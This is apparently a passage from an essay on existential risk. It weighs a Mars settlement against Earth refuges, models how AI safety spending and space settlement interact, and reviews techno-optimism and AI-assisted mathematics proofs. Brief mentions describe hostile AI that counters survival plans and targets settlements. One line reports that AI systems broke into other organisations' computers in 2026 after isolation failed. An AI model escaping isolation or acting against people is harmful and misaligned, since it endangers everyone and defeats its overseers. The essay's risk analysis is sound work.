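The International Space Station has had people aboard since 2000, but they rely on regular deliveries from Earth. The best test of a closed system was Biosphere 2, a set of sealed greenhouses in Arizona covering about three acres. Eight people lived inside for two years from September 1991. Over 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9% to 14.5%, and some of them had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic. The builders had used soil so rich in organic matter that bacteria multiplied and consumed the oxygen. Staff outside pumped in more oxygen, but people on Mars would be months away from the nearest outside help.

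A settlement would also have to make its own medicines, spare parts and eventually computer chips. Making these on Earth requires supply chains involving millions of people. Nobody knows whether people can stay healthy or have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is about 38% of Earth's. The Space Review describes the limited research on partial gravity as unpromising. It presents large rotating habitats in open space as a better option, since they could imitate Earth's gravity, but they would need even more construction.

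Gottlieb cites a 2019 study by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt for the estimate that building a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. He treats food as a minimal test of independence, so full independence could take longer. A smaller settlement would need less food, but it would also have fewer people to make everything else.

The rockets are improving. Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX hopes will take people to Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, although AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) reports that SpaceX ended the flight early for safety. On the next flight, in November, the upper stage circled the Earth 14 times and returned to its launch tower, which caught it with mechanical arms. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) adds that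 the lower stage went off course and destroyed itself. SpaceX had not yet shown it could transfer fuel between ships in orbit. Starship uses most of its fuel to reach orbit, so it can't carry a heavy load to the Moon or Mars without refilling.

SpaceX has delayed its plans for Mars. In 2017 Musk hoped to land cargo there in 2022 and send people in 2024. In February 2026, Hi-News.ru reported that he had made Mars secondary to the Moon, which is only a few days away, and was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027. By October, the schedule for the first landing had slipped about nine months, to the end of 2027, according to *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026). VietNamNet's *SpaceX sẽ làm gì tiếp theo sau kỳ tích Starship vừa lập?* (2026) describes crewed flights to Mars as a long-term ambition without a firm timetable. It lists radiation, life support, making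 fuel on Mars and landing safely among the unsolved problems.

NASA's immediate goal is also the Moon. Its Artemis II mission took astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. According to NASA (2026), Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit in 2027, where four astronauts will practise docking with test versions of landers from SpaceX and its competitor Blue Origin. Artemis IV is then supposed to land people on the Moon in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA won't choose between the landers until tests show which is better. The agency also wants a permanent base there, but the urgency comes from competition rather than concern about survival. In *'I think we will prevail'* (2026), NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, describes "a real space race" with China.

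If people landed on Mars in 2035 and the estimate for food is right, the settlement couldn't feed a million people before 2135. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, and Garrett thinks ASI could be only decades away. Unless those dates are badly wrong, people will have to get through the arrival of advanced AI without a self-sufficient settlement on another planet. AI might speed up the work, and Garrett expects it to be a key tool for settling other planets, but the settlement would then depend on the technology it was meant to protect people from.

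### Refuges on Earth

Sealed refuges on Earth could protect people from many of the same disasters. Nick D and Rob S (2019) compared refuges with space colonies in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, an essay for a contest in which people who disagreed had to write together. One began by favouring colonies and the other refuges, but they ended up agreeing that people should build refuges on Earth first.

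They took Musk's estimate that a self-sustaining city of a million people on Mars would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion, and scaled it down to 16,000 people, which gives $1.6 billion to $160 billion. For the refuge, they used the price, about $1 billion, of the world's largest office building, which has enough space for 4,000 families. At the lowest estimate, Mars looks only slightly more expensive than the refuge.

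That comparison favours Mars too much. The Martian figure covers only transport and assumes that SpaceX will meet its price targets. Gottlieb gives the cost of reaching low Earth orbit as $54,500 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and reports that the Falcon 9 cut launch costs by a factor of 20. SpaceX's target for Starship is $10 per kilogram. Scaling down by population is also misleading, because 16,000 people need nearly as many kinds of machine as a million do. The figure for the refuge is too low as well, since an office building doesn't include farms, power stations or a sealed air supply. But people in a refuge often wouldn't need to be completely self-sufficient. After a pandemic, for example, they could eventually go outside, breathe the air and salvage machines, taking care to avoid infection.

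Refuges on several continents could protect people from a pandemic or from the years of cold after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. A large enough impact might destroy them all, but a space colony would be safe. Nick D and Rob S think a colony would also do better against a rogue AI, but Ord's argument gives good reason to doubt that. *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* notes that the researcher Nick Beckstead has questioned how useful refuges would be. One reason for doubt is that submarines, military bunkers and isolated communities already offer some protection, so a new refuge would matter only in a disaster that killed everyone in those places but spared the refuge. This also reduces the value of a settlement on Mars, but by less, because fewer disasters could reach it.

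Nick D and Rob S unexpectedly found that colonies have the advantage of being harder to close than refuges. A government could close an expensive refuge after a few quiet decades, when the danger no longer seemed real, but bringing thousands of settlers home from Mars would cost billions of dollars and take years. A colony might therefore still be there when a catastrophe came. But for the same reason, the settlers couldn't escape if something went wrong with their air.

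## Do space programmes and AI safety work reinforce each other?

Garrett urges both AI regulation and the settlement of other worlds, which can naturally be called complementary in the everyday sense that they cover different dangers. Economists call two things complements only if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with a torch and batteries. They call them substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, as with an umbrella and a raincoat.

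Space programmes and AI safety work (research, testing and regulation meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm) address some different dangers, since AI regulation cannot deflect an asteroid. Whether they are economic complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, depends on the danger and on when it arrives.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover from it.

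An event causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so the chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, a 50% chance of then becoming global, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. The chance of extinction is 1%. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which is easiest to halve. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

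Most AI safety work is meant to prevent harm by testing systems before release, training them to be less likely to harm people, and banning the most dangerous ones. Some work is meant to limit harm once it has begun, for example by finding ways to shut down a system that is doing damage.

Space programmes contribute to all three layers. Deflecting an asteroid is prevention, satellite images of a disaster help people respond to it, and a self-sustaining settlement would provide resilience. Satellites could also help to prevent an AI catastrophe, and they could do so now, without any settlement in space. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check that the other was keeping to arms agreements, and large data centres are also visible from orbit. Satellites can't show what the computers inside are doing, so a treaty on AI would also need inspectors.

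Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest settling other planets as a future defence against dangers that would reach every habitable place on Earth, such as a deadly toxin spread throughout the atmosphere. They put hostile AI in a different category, "agency risk", in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. Such an enemy can anticipate and counter survival plans.

### Protection against the same danger

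How much protection against AI would a settlement add? Let *a* be the chance that AI kills everyone on Earth. Let *s* be the chance that a self-sustaining settlement exists by then, and *c* the chance that the same catastrophe destroys the settlement too. The settlement saves humanity only if it exists and escapes, which has probability *s*(1 − *c*). The chance that humanity dies out is therefore

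*a*[1 − *s*(1 − *c*)]

Without a settlement, the chance would be *a*, so the settlement removes *a*(1 − *c*)*s* of the risk. This amount is proportional to *a*, so if safety work halves the chance of an AI catastrophe, it also halves the protection the settlement adds. A better settlement also makes each reduction in *a* matter less to humanity's survival, so safety work and the settlement are substitutes against the same danger.

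If *a* is 10%, *s* is 5% and *c* is 90%, the settlement lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.95%, or by 0.05 percentage points. Cutting *a* by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, would lower the risk by about one percentage point, 20 times as much. These values are only illustrations, and the result changes a great deal if we are more optimistic about the settlement. The table shows how many percentage points of risk the settlement removes when *a* is 10%.

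| Chance that AI destroys the settlement too (*c*) | 5% chance that it exists in time (*s*) | 50% chance that it exists in time (*s*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The settlement does better than a one-tenth cut in AI risk only in the bottom right corner, where both numbers are favourable. People may therefore agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about Mars as protection against it, because they differ on whether a settlement could be ready in time and whether an AI would reach it.

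The chance *c* measures common-cause failure, which engineers have often underestimated. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, so that a leak in one would leave two working. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and flying metal disabled all three. The pilots reached an airport, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. If the systems had failed independently, each with a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of losing all three would have been one in a billion, but that calculation leaves out any single event that can disable them all.

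The metal wasn't aimed at the hydraulics, but a hostile AI might aim at the settlement. A high value of *c* is therefore reasonable for anyone who expects an AI to try to kill everyone. A lower value makes more sense if the catastrophe is a nuclear war that AI systems escalate.

In the pessimistic corner of the table, the settlement makes each reduction in *a* only 0.5% less valuable for humanity's survival, so a government with a Mars programme would have almost no reason to do less AI safety work. In the optimistic corner, it makes each reduction 25% less valuable.

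The formula also overstates the settlement's value, because it measures only whether humanity survives. If AI killed everyone on Earth but a city of a million people on Mars survived, about eight billion people would have died, whereas AI safety work that prevented the catastrophe would have saved them too.

### Protection against different dangers

A settlement could also protect against dangers other than AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, on Mars as well as on Earth, and an independent 1% chance of another disaster that people could survive only on Mars. Humanity's chance of survival is 89.1% (0.90 × 0.99) without a settlement and 90% with one, so the settlement adds 0.9 percentage points. If AI safety work eliminated the AI risk, the settlement would add 1 percentage point, because the people it saved from the other disaster would no longer face a 10% chance of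 being killed by AI.

When AI safety work and space settlement protect against different dangers, each makes the other slightly more valuable. The economists William Dow, Tomas Philipson and Xavier Sala-i-Martin argued similarly in 1999 that a cure for one disease is worth more to patients who are unlikely to die soon of another. The effect is large only when one of the risks is large. If AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk would make protection against asteroids ten times as valuable.

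### Buying time for a settlement

AI safety work could do more for settlement by giving people time to build it. If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate *h* per year and a settlement takes *T* years to become self-sustaining, the chance that it is ready before a catastrophe is at most

exp(−*hT*)

This is an upper limit because the project could also fail for other reasons. If settlement takes 100 years, which may be optimistic, the limit is 14% at a yearly risk of 2% and 90% at a yearly risk of 0.1%. Safety work that cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.1% would therefore raise the highest possible value of *s* more than sixfold.

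But a safer world is also less likely to need the settlement. We can combine the two effects by looking at the next 200 years. A settlement that takes 100 years to build can save humanity only from a catastrophe in the second of those centuries. In the table, we assume that a settlement has a one in ten chance of surviving such a catastrophe.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of none in the first century | Chance that it comes in the second century | Chance that the settlement saves humanity |
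| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 14% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.7% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |

Cutting the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.7% doubles the value of the settlement, because people are much more likely to finish it. In that range, AI safety work and settlement are complements. Cutting the risk further, to 0.1%, makes the settlement less than half as valuable, because people probably won't need it. But the further cut also raises the chance of two centuries without a catastrophe from 25% to 82%, so the settlement's lower value is no reason to stop at 0.7%.

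Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 total risk over the next hundred years corresponds to about 0.18% a year. If that rate continued, we would already be in the range where safety work makes a settlement less valuable. But a constant rate describes AI risk poorly if most of the danger comes when people first build ASI. If that happens in a few decades, a settlement that takes a century will be too late to protect anyone from it. Getting through those decades safely would still let people finish the settlement and use it against later dangers.

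A disaster can also stop the project without killing everyone, since a damaged economy might be unable to build rockets or supply a half-finished colony. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that one catastrophe can weaken our defences against the next. Their example is the worst accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife. An attack on another airport had diverted so many flights to Tenerife that planes couldn't use their usual separate routes to the runway. For a settlement, *h* should therefore include disasters that merely wreck the economy, and AI safety work that prevents them also helps the project.

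AI might also shorten *T* by helping with the work, as Garrett expects. If AI cut the time from 100 years to 50 while the yearly risk stayed at 2%, the limit on *s* would rise from 14% to 37%. But the limit depends only on *h* multiplied by *T*, so if developing AI that quickly doubled the yearly risk to 4%, the limit would return to 14%. Relying on the same AI systems as Earth could also raise *c*. If *s* doubled from 5% to 10% but *c* rose from 90% to 95%, the settlement would give no more protection against AI than before.

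### Can a society pay for both?

A society that spends more on one protection has less money for others. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* why this makes it a mistake to assess large catastrophes one at a time. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by the largest share of consumption that a society would permanently give up to avert it.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. The society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either one, but only 60%, not 80%, to avert both, because giving up consumption hurts more as people become poorer. If averting each catastrophe costs 35%, each project is worthwhile on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. But after the society has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what remains and still costs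 35%. It should therefore avert one and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

Starting with the most valuable project can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while averting either of two smaller ones costs 20% and is worth 37.5%. A society that could avert only one should choose the first, but a society that could avert more should avert only the two smaller ones. Even cheap projects that are each worth doing alone may not all be worth doing together. If a society faces many small catastrophes, and averting each costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, it should avert only 17 of them under one standard assumption about how much a loss hurts.

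An American Economic Association summary of Martin and Pindyck's work gives the example of a society deciding whether to pay for asteroid deflection. The society should be somewhat less willing to pay if it has just eliminated the threat of catastrophic climate change. This is because the catastrophes in their model leave survivors who are poorer, and a further loss hurts poor people more. The finding that eliminating the AI risk makes protection against other disasters more valuable concerns extinction, which leaves no survivors, so a high risk of it gives people less to gain from averting anything else. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) adds deaths to the model by converting them into an equivalent loss of wealth or consumption.

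At today's budgets, a country can assess the two programmes separately. Martin and Pindyck accept the usual cost-benefit rule when projects are few and small compared with the economy, and NASA spends about $25 billion a year, or 0.08% of US gross domestic product (GDP). But their warning against assessing projects separately would matter if governments spent as much on AI risk as some economists think they should.

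#### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, the figure US government agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%, although Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

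Jones's main example assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. The 1% figure is lower than the median estimate in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

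Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. But in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending achieved too little (Gilson 2026). In the main example, dividing either the risk or the effectiveness of spending by five reduces the best amount to zero.

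A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) argued that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. For example, research that makes AI systems more obedient can also make them more profitable and so speed up their development. Jones's model allows for the possibility that spending achieves nothing, but not that it increases the risk.

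Jones gives no weight to future generations in his main calculation. The amount people alive today would pay to protect their own lives is enough to justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the vast number of people who might live in the future.

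This argument is much weaker for settlement. A city of a million people on Mars would save about one in 8,000 people, and the rest would get nothing for their money except the knowledge that humanity would continue. Some people would value that highly, and those who care a great deal about future generations might think it worth almost any price. But by Jones's calculation, taxpayers have a selfish reason to fund AI safety work, and they have hardly any to fund a settlement.

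#### What governments and companies spend now

Governments worldwide spent about $135 billion on space in 2024, according to the consultancy Novaspace, and more than half went to defence. Very little of the rest concerns human survival. Planetary defence, which includes finding and deflecting asteroids, receives roughly 1% of NASA's budget, and no government has a programme to build a self-sustaining space settlement.

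Companies spend much more on building AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. Not all of it is for AI, but AI data centres account for much of the recent growth.

There is no comparable figure for AI safety, because companies rarely publish what they spend on it and it is often unclear what to count. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went towards reducing the most serious AI risks in 2020. The total must have grown since then, because Britain alone promised an initial £100 million in 2023 for the body that became its AI Security Institute. Even if the total is now $1 billion, 20 times the 2020 estimate, it is a twenty-fifth of NASA's budget and about 0.14% of what those four companies planned to invest. According to Gilson, Jones recommends spending at least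 1% of US GDP, which would be more than $310 billion a year.

We can't tell from these totals what the next billion dollars would achieve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule is to ask how much it would cost to halve each risk, and nobody has a reliable answer for AI. But the first billion dollars spent on a neglected kind of work usually achieves more than the hundredth, which is a reason to expand AI safety work before spending large sums on settlement.

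One reason for the gap is that research that makes AI safe benefits every country, including those that don't pay for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. By contrast, a country that lands people on the Moon keeps the prestige for itself. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds it hard to dispute that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but notes that Jones doesn't say who should do it. Jones has suggested a tax on the specialised chips used for AI, which would at least make developers contribute.

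### Would an escape plan make people careless?

A plan to escape into space could also weaken efforts to look after the Earth. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard, as when someone with theft insurance stops locking their bicycle. In *On the Future* (2018), the astronomer Martin Rees called it a dangerous delusion to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems.

Even slight carelessness could cancel the benefit of a weak settlement. With the pessimistic values of *s* = 5% and *c* = 90%, the settlement would do more harm than good if it made people careless enough to let the AI risk rise from 10% to above 10.05%. With both values at 50%, the risk would have to rise above 13.3%. People might also become careless as soon as they believed in the plan, perhaps a century before the settlement could survive without supplies.

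But people don't always become less careful when they are protected. When Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws in 2003, they found no sign that drivers had started taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that car safety rules in the United States had saved few lives because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. A city on Mars would give people on Earth even less reason to relax than seat belts gave drivers, because it would protect only its inhabitants.

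A few powerful people might be an exception if they expected to leave Earth, or if they thought it was enough for humanity to survive somewhere. Their interests would then differ from everyone else's. Elon Musk is the obvious person to consider, because he runs both a rocket company and an AI company. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments and also founded the AI company, so either side could cite his actions as evidence.

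AI safety work can also make people careless. The companies whose AI systems broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 had relied on isolation that didn't work. If better safety methods halve the danger of each AI system, but companies feel safe enough to release systems that would otherwise be three times as dangerous, the total danger rises by half.

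## Is transformative technology mainly a source of progress?

Precautions take money and time, and some people think the real miscalculation is the fear behind them, which makes societies too slow to use transformative technologies. They make four claims: past technologies brought large net gains, further knowledge solves the problems technologies cause, delaying benefits out of fear leads to deaths, and AI speeds up discovery itself. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

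### The case for optimism

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how technological progress became continuous. He argues that for most of history people invented useful things without knowing why they worked, so improvements soon ran out. A brewer who knows that yeast is alive, for example, can work out what to change in a recipe that he could otherwise improve only by luck. After about 1800, scientists increasingly explained why techniques worked, and better techniques gave them better instruments, so growth continued.

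The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that people also solve the problems growth creates. When a material becomes scarce its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or invent a substitute. In 1980 he bet Paul Ehrlich, whose famine forecast had failed, that the prices of five metals would not rise faster than inflation over the next ten years. They fell in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

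The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge, so all evils come from not knowing enough. He accepts that new solutions will bring new problems, but thinks we can solve those too.

Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm owns stakes in AI companies, makes the strongest claim about delay. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". He lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes.

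In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says he thinks powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Unlike Andreessen, he also takes the risks seriously, because he sees them as the main obstacle to these benefits. He has since called for slower development of frontier AI.

### How large were the gains?

| Measure | Earlier | More recent |
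| --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy at birth, worldwide | 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) |
| Children who die before the age of five | About 36% (1900) | Under 4% (2023) |
| People in extreme poverty | 76% (1820) | 10% (2018) |
| Work needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light | 5.4 hours (1800) | 0.4 seconds (1992) |

Life expectancy was as low as 32 partly because so many small children died, so the figure doesn't mean that most adults died in their thirties. Much of the later increase came from saving young children.

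The poverty figures are Michail Moatsos's estimates of how many people couldn't afford enough food, heat and basic shelter. The world's population grew about sevenfold over the period, so roughly 800 million people were extremely poor at both dates. The World Bank instead counts people living on less than $3 a day, and its figures fall from about 43% of the world's population in 1990 to about 10% in 2025.

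The figures for light come from the economist William Nordhaus, who burned wood in his own fireplace and oil in a Roman lamp to measure how brightly they shone. In 1800, when people used tallow candles, an average worker had to work about 45,000 times as long as in 1992 to buy a thousand lumen-hours of light, which is about what a bright household bulb gives in an hour.

Life expectancy already reflects deaths from car crashes, coal smoke, leaded petrol and modern weapons, so the extra 41 years are a gain even after those deaths. But it leaves out harm to animals and damage still to come, such as much of the effect of climate change. The price of light leaves out even more, because the price of electric light in 1992 didn't include the cost of illness caused by power station smoke.

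It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from technology. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy and income across countries in the 1930s and the 1960s. People were living longer even in countries that were no richer, and he concluded that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the worldwide gain. Much of the rest came from inventions such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides, but these saved millions of lives only because governments and health workers delivered them.

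The claim of large net gains passes this test, but it doesn't support Andreessen's objection to precaution. Over the same period, governments took lead out of petrol, phased out CFCs, stopped most nuclear tests in the atmosphere and made drug companies test their products. The gains came from technology together with these restrictions, so they can't show that we would have done better without the restrictions.

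Simon's bet is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later tested the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten of them. Simon's explanation of how people solve shortages is more useful than the bet's result, because we can use it to predict when a solution is likely. Copper becomes expensive long before it runs out, so users have time and a motive to respond. CFCs didn't become more expensive as they damaged the ozone layer. Chemists had to discover the damage, and governments had to create a motive to respond by signing a treaty. An AI developer may likewise get no warning from rising costs as its system becomes dangerous.

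### Why averages say little about ruin

Suppose there are many worlds, and in each one technology makes people 2% richer every year but also has a 0.5% chance every year of killing everyone there. After a century, about 61% of the worlds would still have people, who would be more than seven times as rich as people were at the start. Their historians would record steady progress. Average income across all the worlds would also look excellent, at 4.4 times its starting level, even if we counted the 39% of worlds where everyone had died as having no income.

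Records of progress may be misleading because only surviving societies can compile them, although philosophers dispute how much this distorts the picture. Even without that problem, 125 years of survival would be weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. If the risk had been the same every year since 1900, surviving this long would rule out only yearly risks above 2.4%, with 95% confidence. A yearly risk of 1% would give us a 28% chance of surviving that long and a 63% chance of dying out in the next hundred years. The risk was almost certainly much lower than that for most of the period, since nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945. The early decades therefore provide hardly any evidence about technologies that could kill everyone, and no year of the record includes superintelligent AI.

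This objection defeats the inference that AI will turn out well because most technologies have. It doesn't apply to Deutsch, who doesn't believe we can predict the future from the past. In his book he criticises Martin Rees for giving civilisation only a 50% chance of surviving this century, arguing that nobody can know the odds because the outcome depends on knowledge nobody has created yet. But if he is right, nobody can be confident of a good outcome either. And even if people can solve a problem, they may not solve it in time. Deutsch accepts this, which is why he wants societies to create knowledge and wealth quickly, so that they can respond to dangers they failed to foresee.

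*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, draws the same lesson from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who insist on knowing how everything will turn out can't do anything. It says that rich, technologically advanced nations can deal with problems as they happen, "assuming adequate governance". That is a large assumption for AI, where much of the disagreement is about adequate governance. The approach also works only if the first serious mistake leaves someone able to respond.

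### The cost of standing still

Optimists can reply that stagnation isn't safe either. About 62 million people die each year, nearly five million of them children under five. If a new treatment could prevent 1% of all deaths, each year of delay would result in about 620,000 more deaths.

The delay in introducing the first malaria vaccine probably led to many deaths. Europe's medicines regulator gave the vaccine a favourable opinion in July 2015, but the World Health Organization wanted a large pilot programme first. Earlier trials had found more cases of meningitis among vaccinated children and more deaths among vaccinated girls, which might have been due to chance. Finding the money and preparing the programme took until 2019, and the WHO recommended wide use in October 2021. The pilot did not confirm these risks, and it found that deaths among eligible children fell by about 13%. Malaria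 killed more than two million young children in the six years between the regulator's opinion and the WHO's recommendation. The vaccine could have saved only some of them, and manufacturers could not have supplied everyone at once.

Stagnation also leaves existing dangers in place. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out, and it would still be killing people if invention had stopped in 1900. If we stopped now, we would keep our nuclear weapons and our ability to alter viruses, but we wouldn't develop better defences against them. Some economists have used this point in a formal argument that faster growth lowers total risk.

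So fear of a technology can kill people. Whether fear of AI would do so depends on what the precaution stops and how soon the benefit would have arrived. Delaying an AI system that could design medicines might lead to deaths, but requiring developers to isolate their test agents properly probably wouldn't delay any vaccine. Andreessen's charge of murder also depends on AI soon saving many people, which in turn depends on how much it speeds up research.

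### AI and mathematics

The best evidence so far that AI speeds up discovery comes from mathematics, although an early claim was an embarrassing mistake. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which remain open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, which was useful but wasn't new mathematics.

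In August 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI set up a stricter test. It asked Bloom to choose the open Erdős problems he thought most difficult and interesting, and he picked 68. An AI system gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other systems solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of over $220,000. Epoch called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

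That description soon looked too cautious. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes any solutions that people found unaided, but many came from a single release by OpenAI.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, written mostly by an AI model it had not released. It withdrew three within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. It also revised another 14.

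OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had not solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed complete solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model tried. The work was also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000.

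Checking the results takes much longer. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, one of which had a formal check, and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal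 editor.

A Lean check confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem people care about. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

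#### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most famous open problem in their subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof and the wording of the statement after running several independent checking programs (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

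Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

It is less clear how much time AI saved. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shown other mathematicians parts of his own proof, written without AI, and they are now checking a 900-page draft. If the draft is correct, people would have had a proof at about the same time anyway. We can't measure how much AI speeds up a discovery without knowing when it would otherwise have happened, and we don't know that for most of these problems.

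People also cite the proof as evidence in the debate about AI's dangers. In a 2014 version of Bostrom's story, a machine turns the solar system into a calculator to resolve this same hypothesis. Claude helped prove it without causing such a disaster, but Bostrom was describing a far more powerful system. Yudkowsky took the result as a sign that dangerously advanced AI is close. *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability might not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming.

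#### Do the proofs help anyone?

The Riemann Hypothesis has no immediate practical use. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone but doubted it would change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

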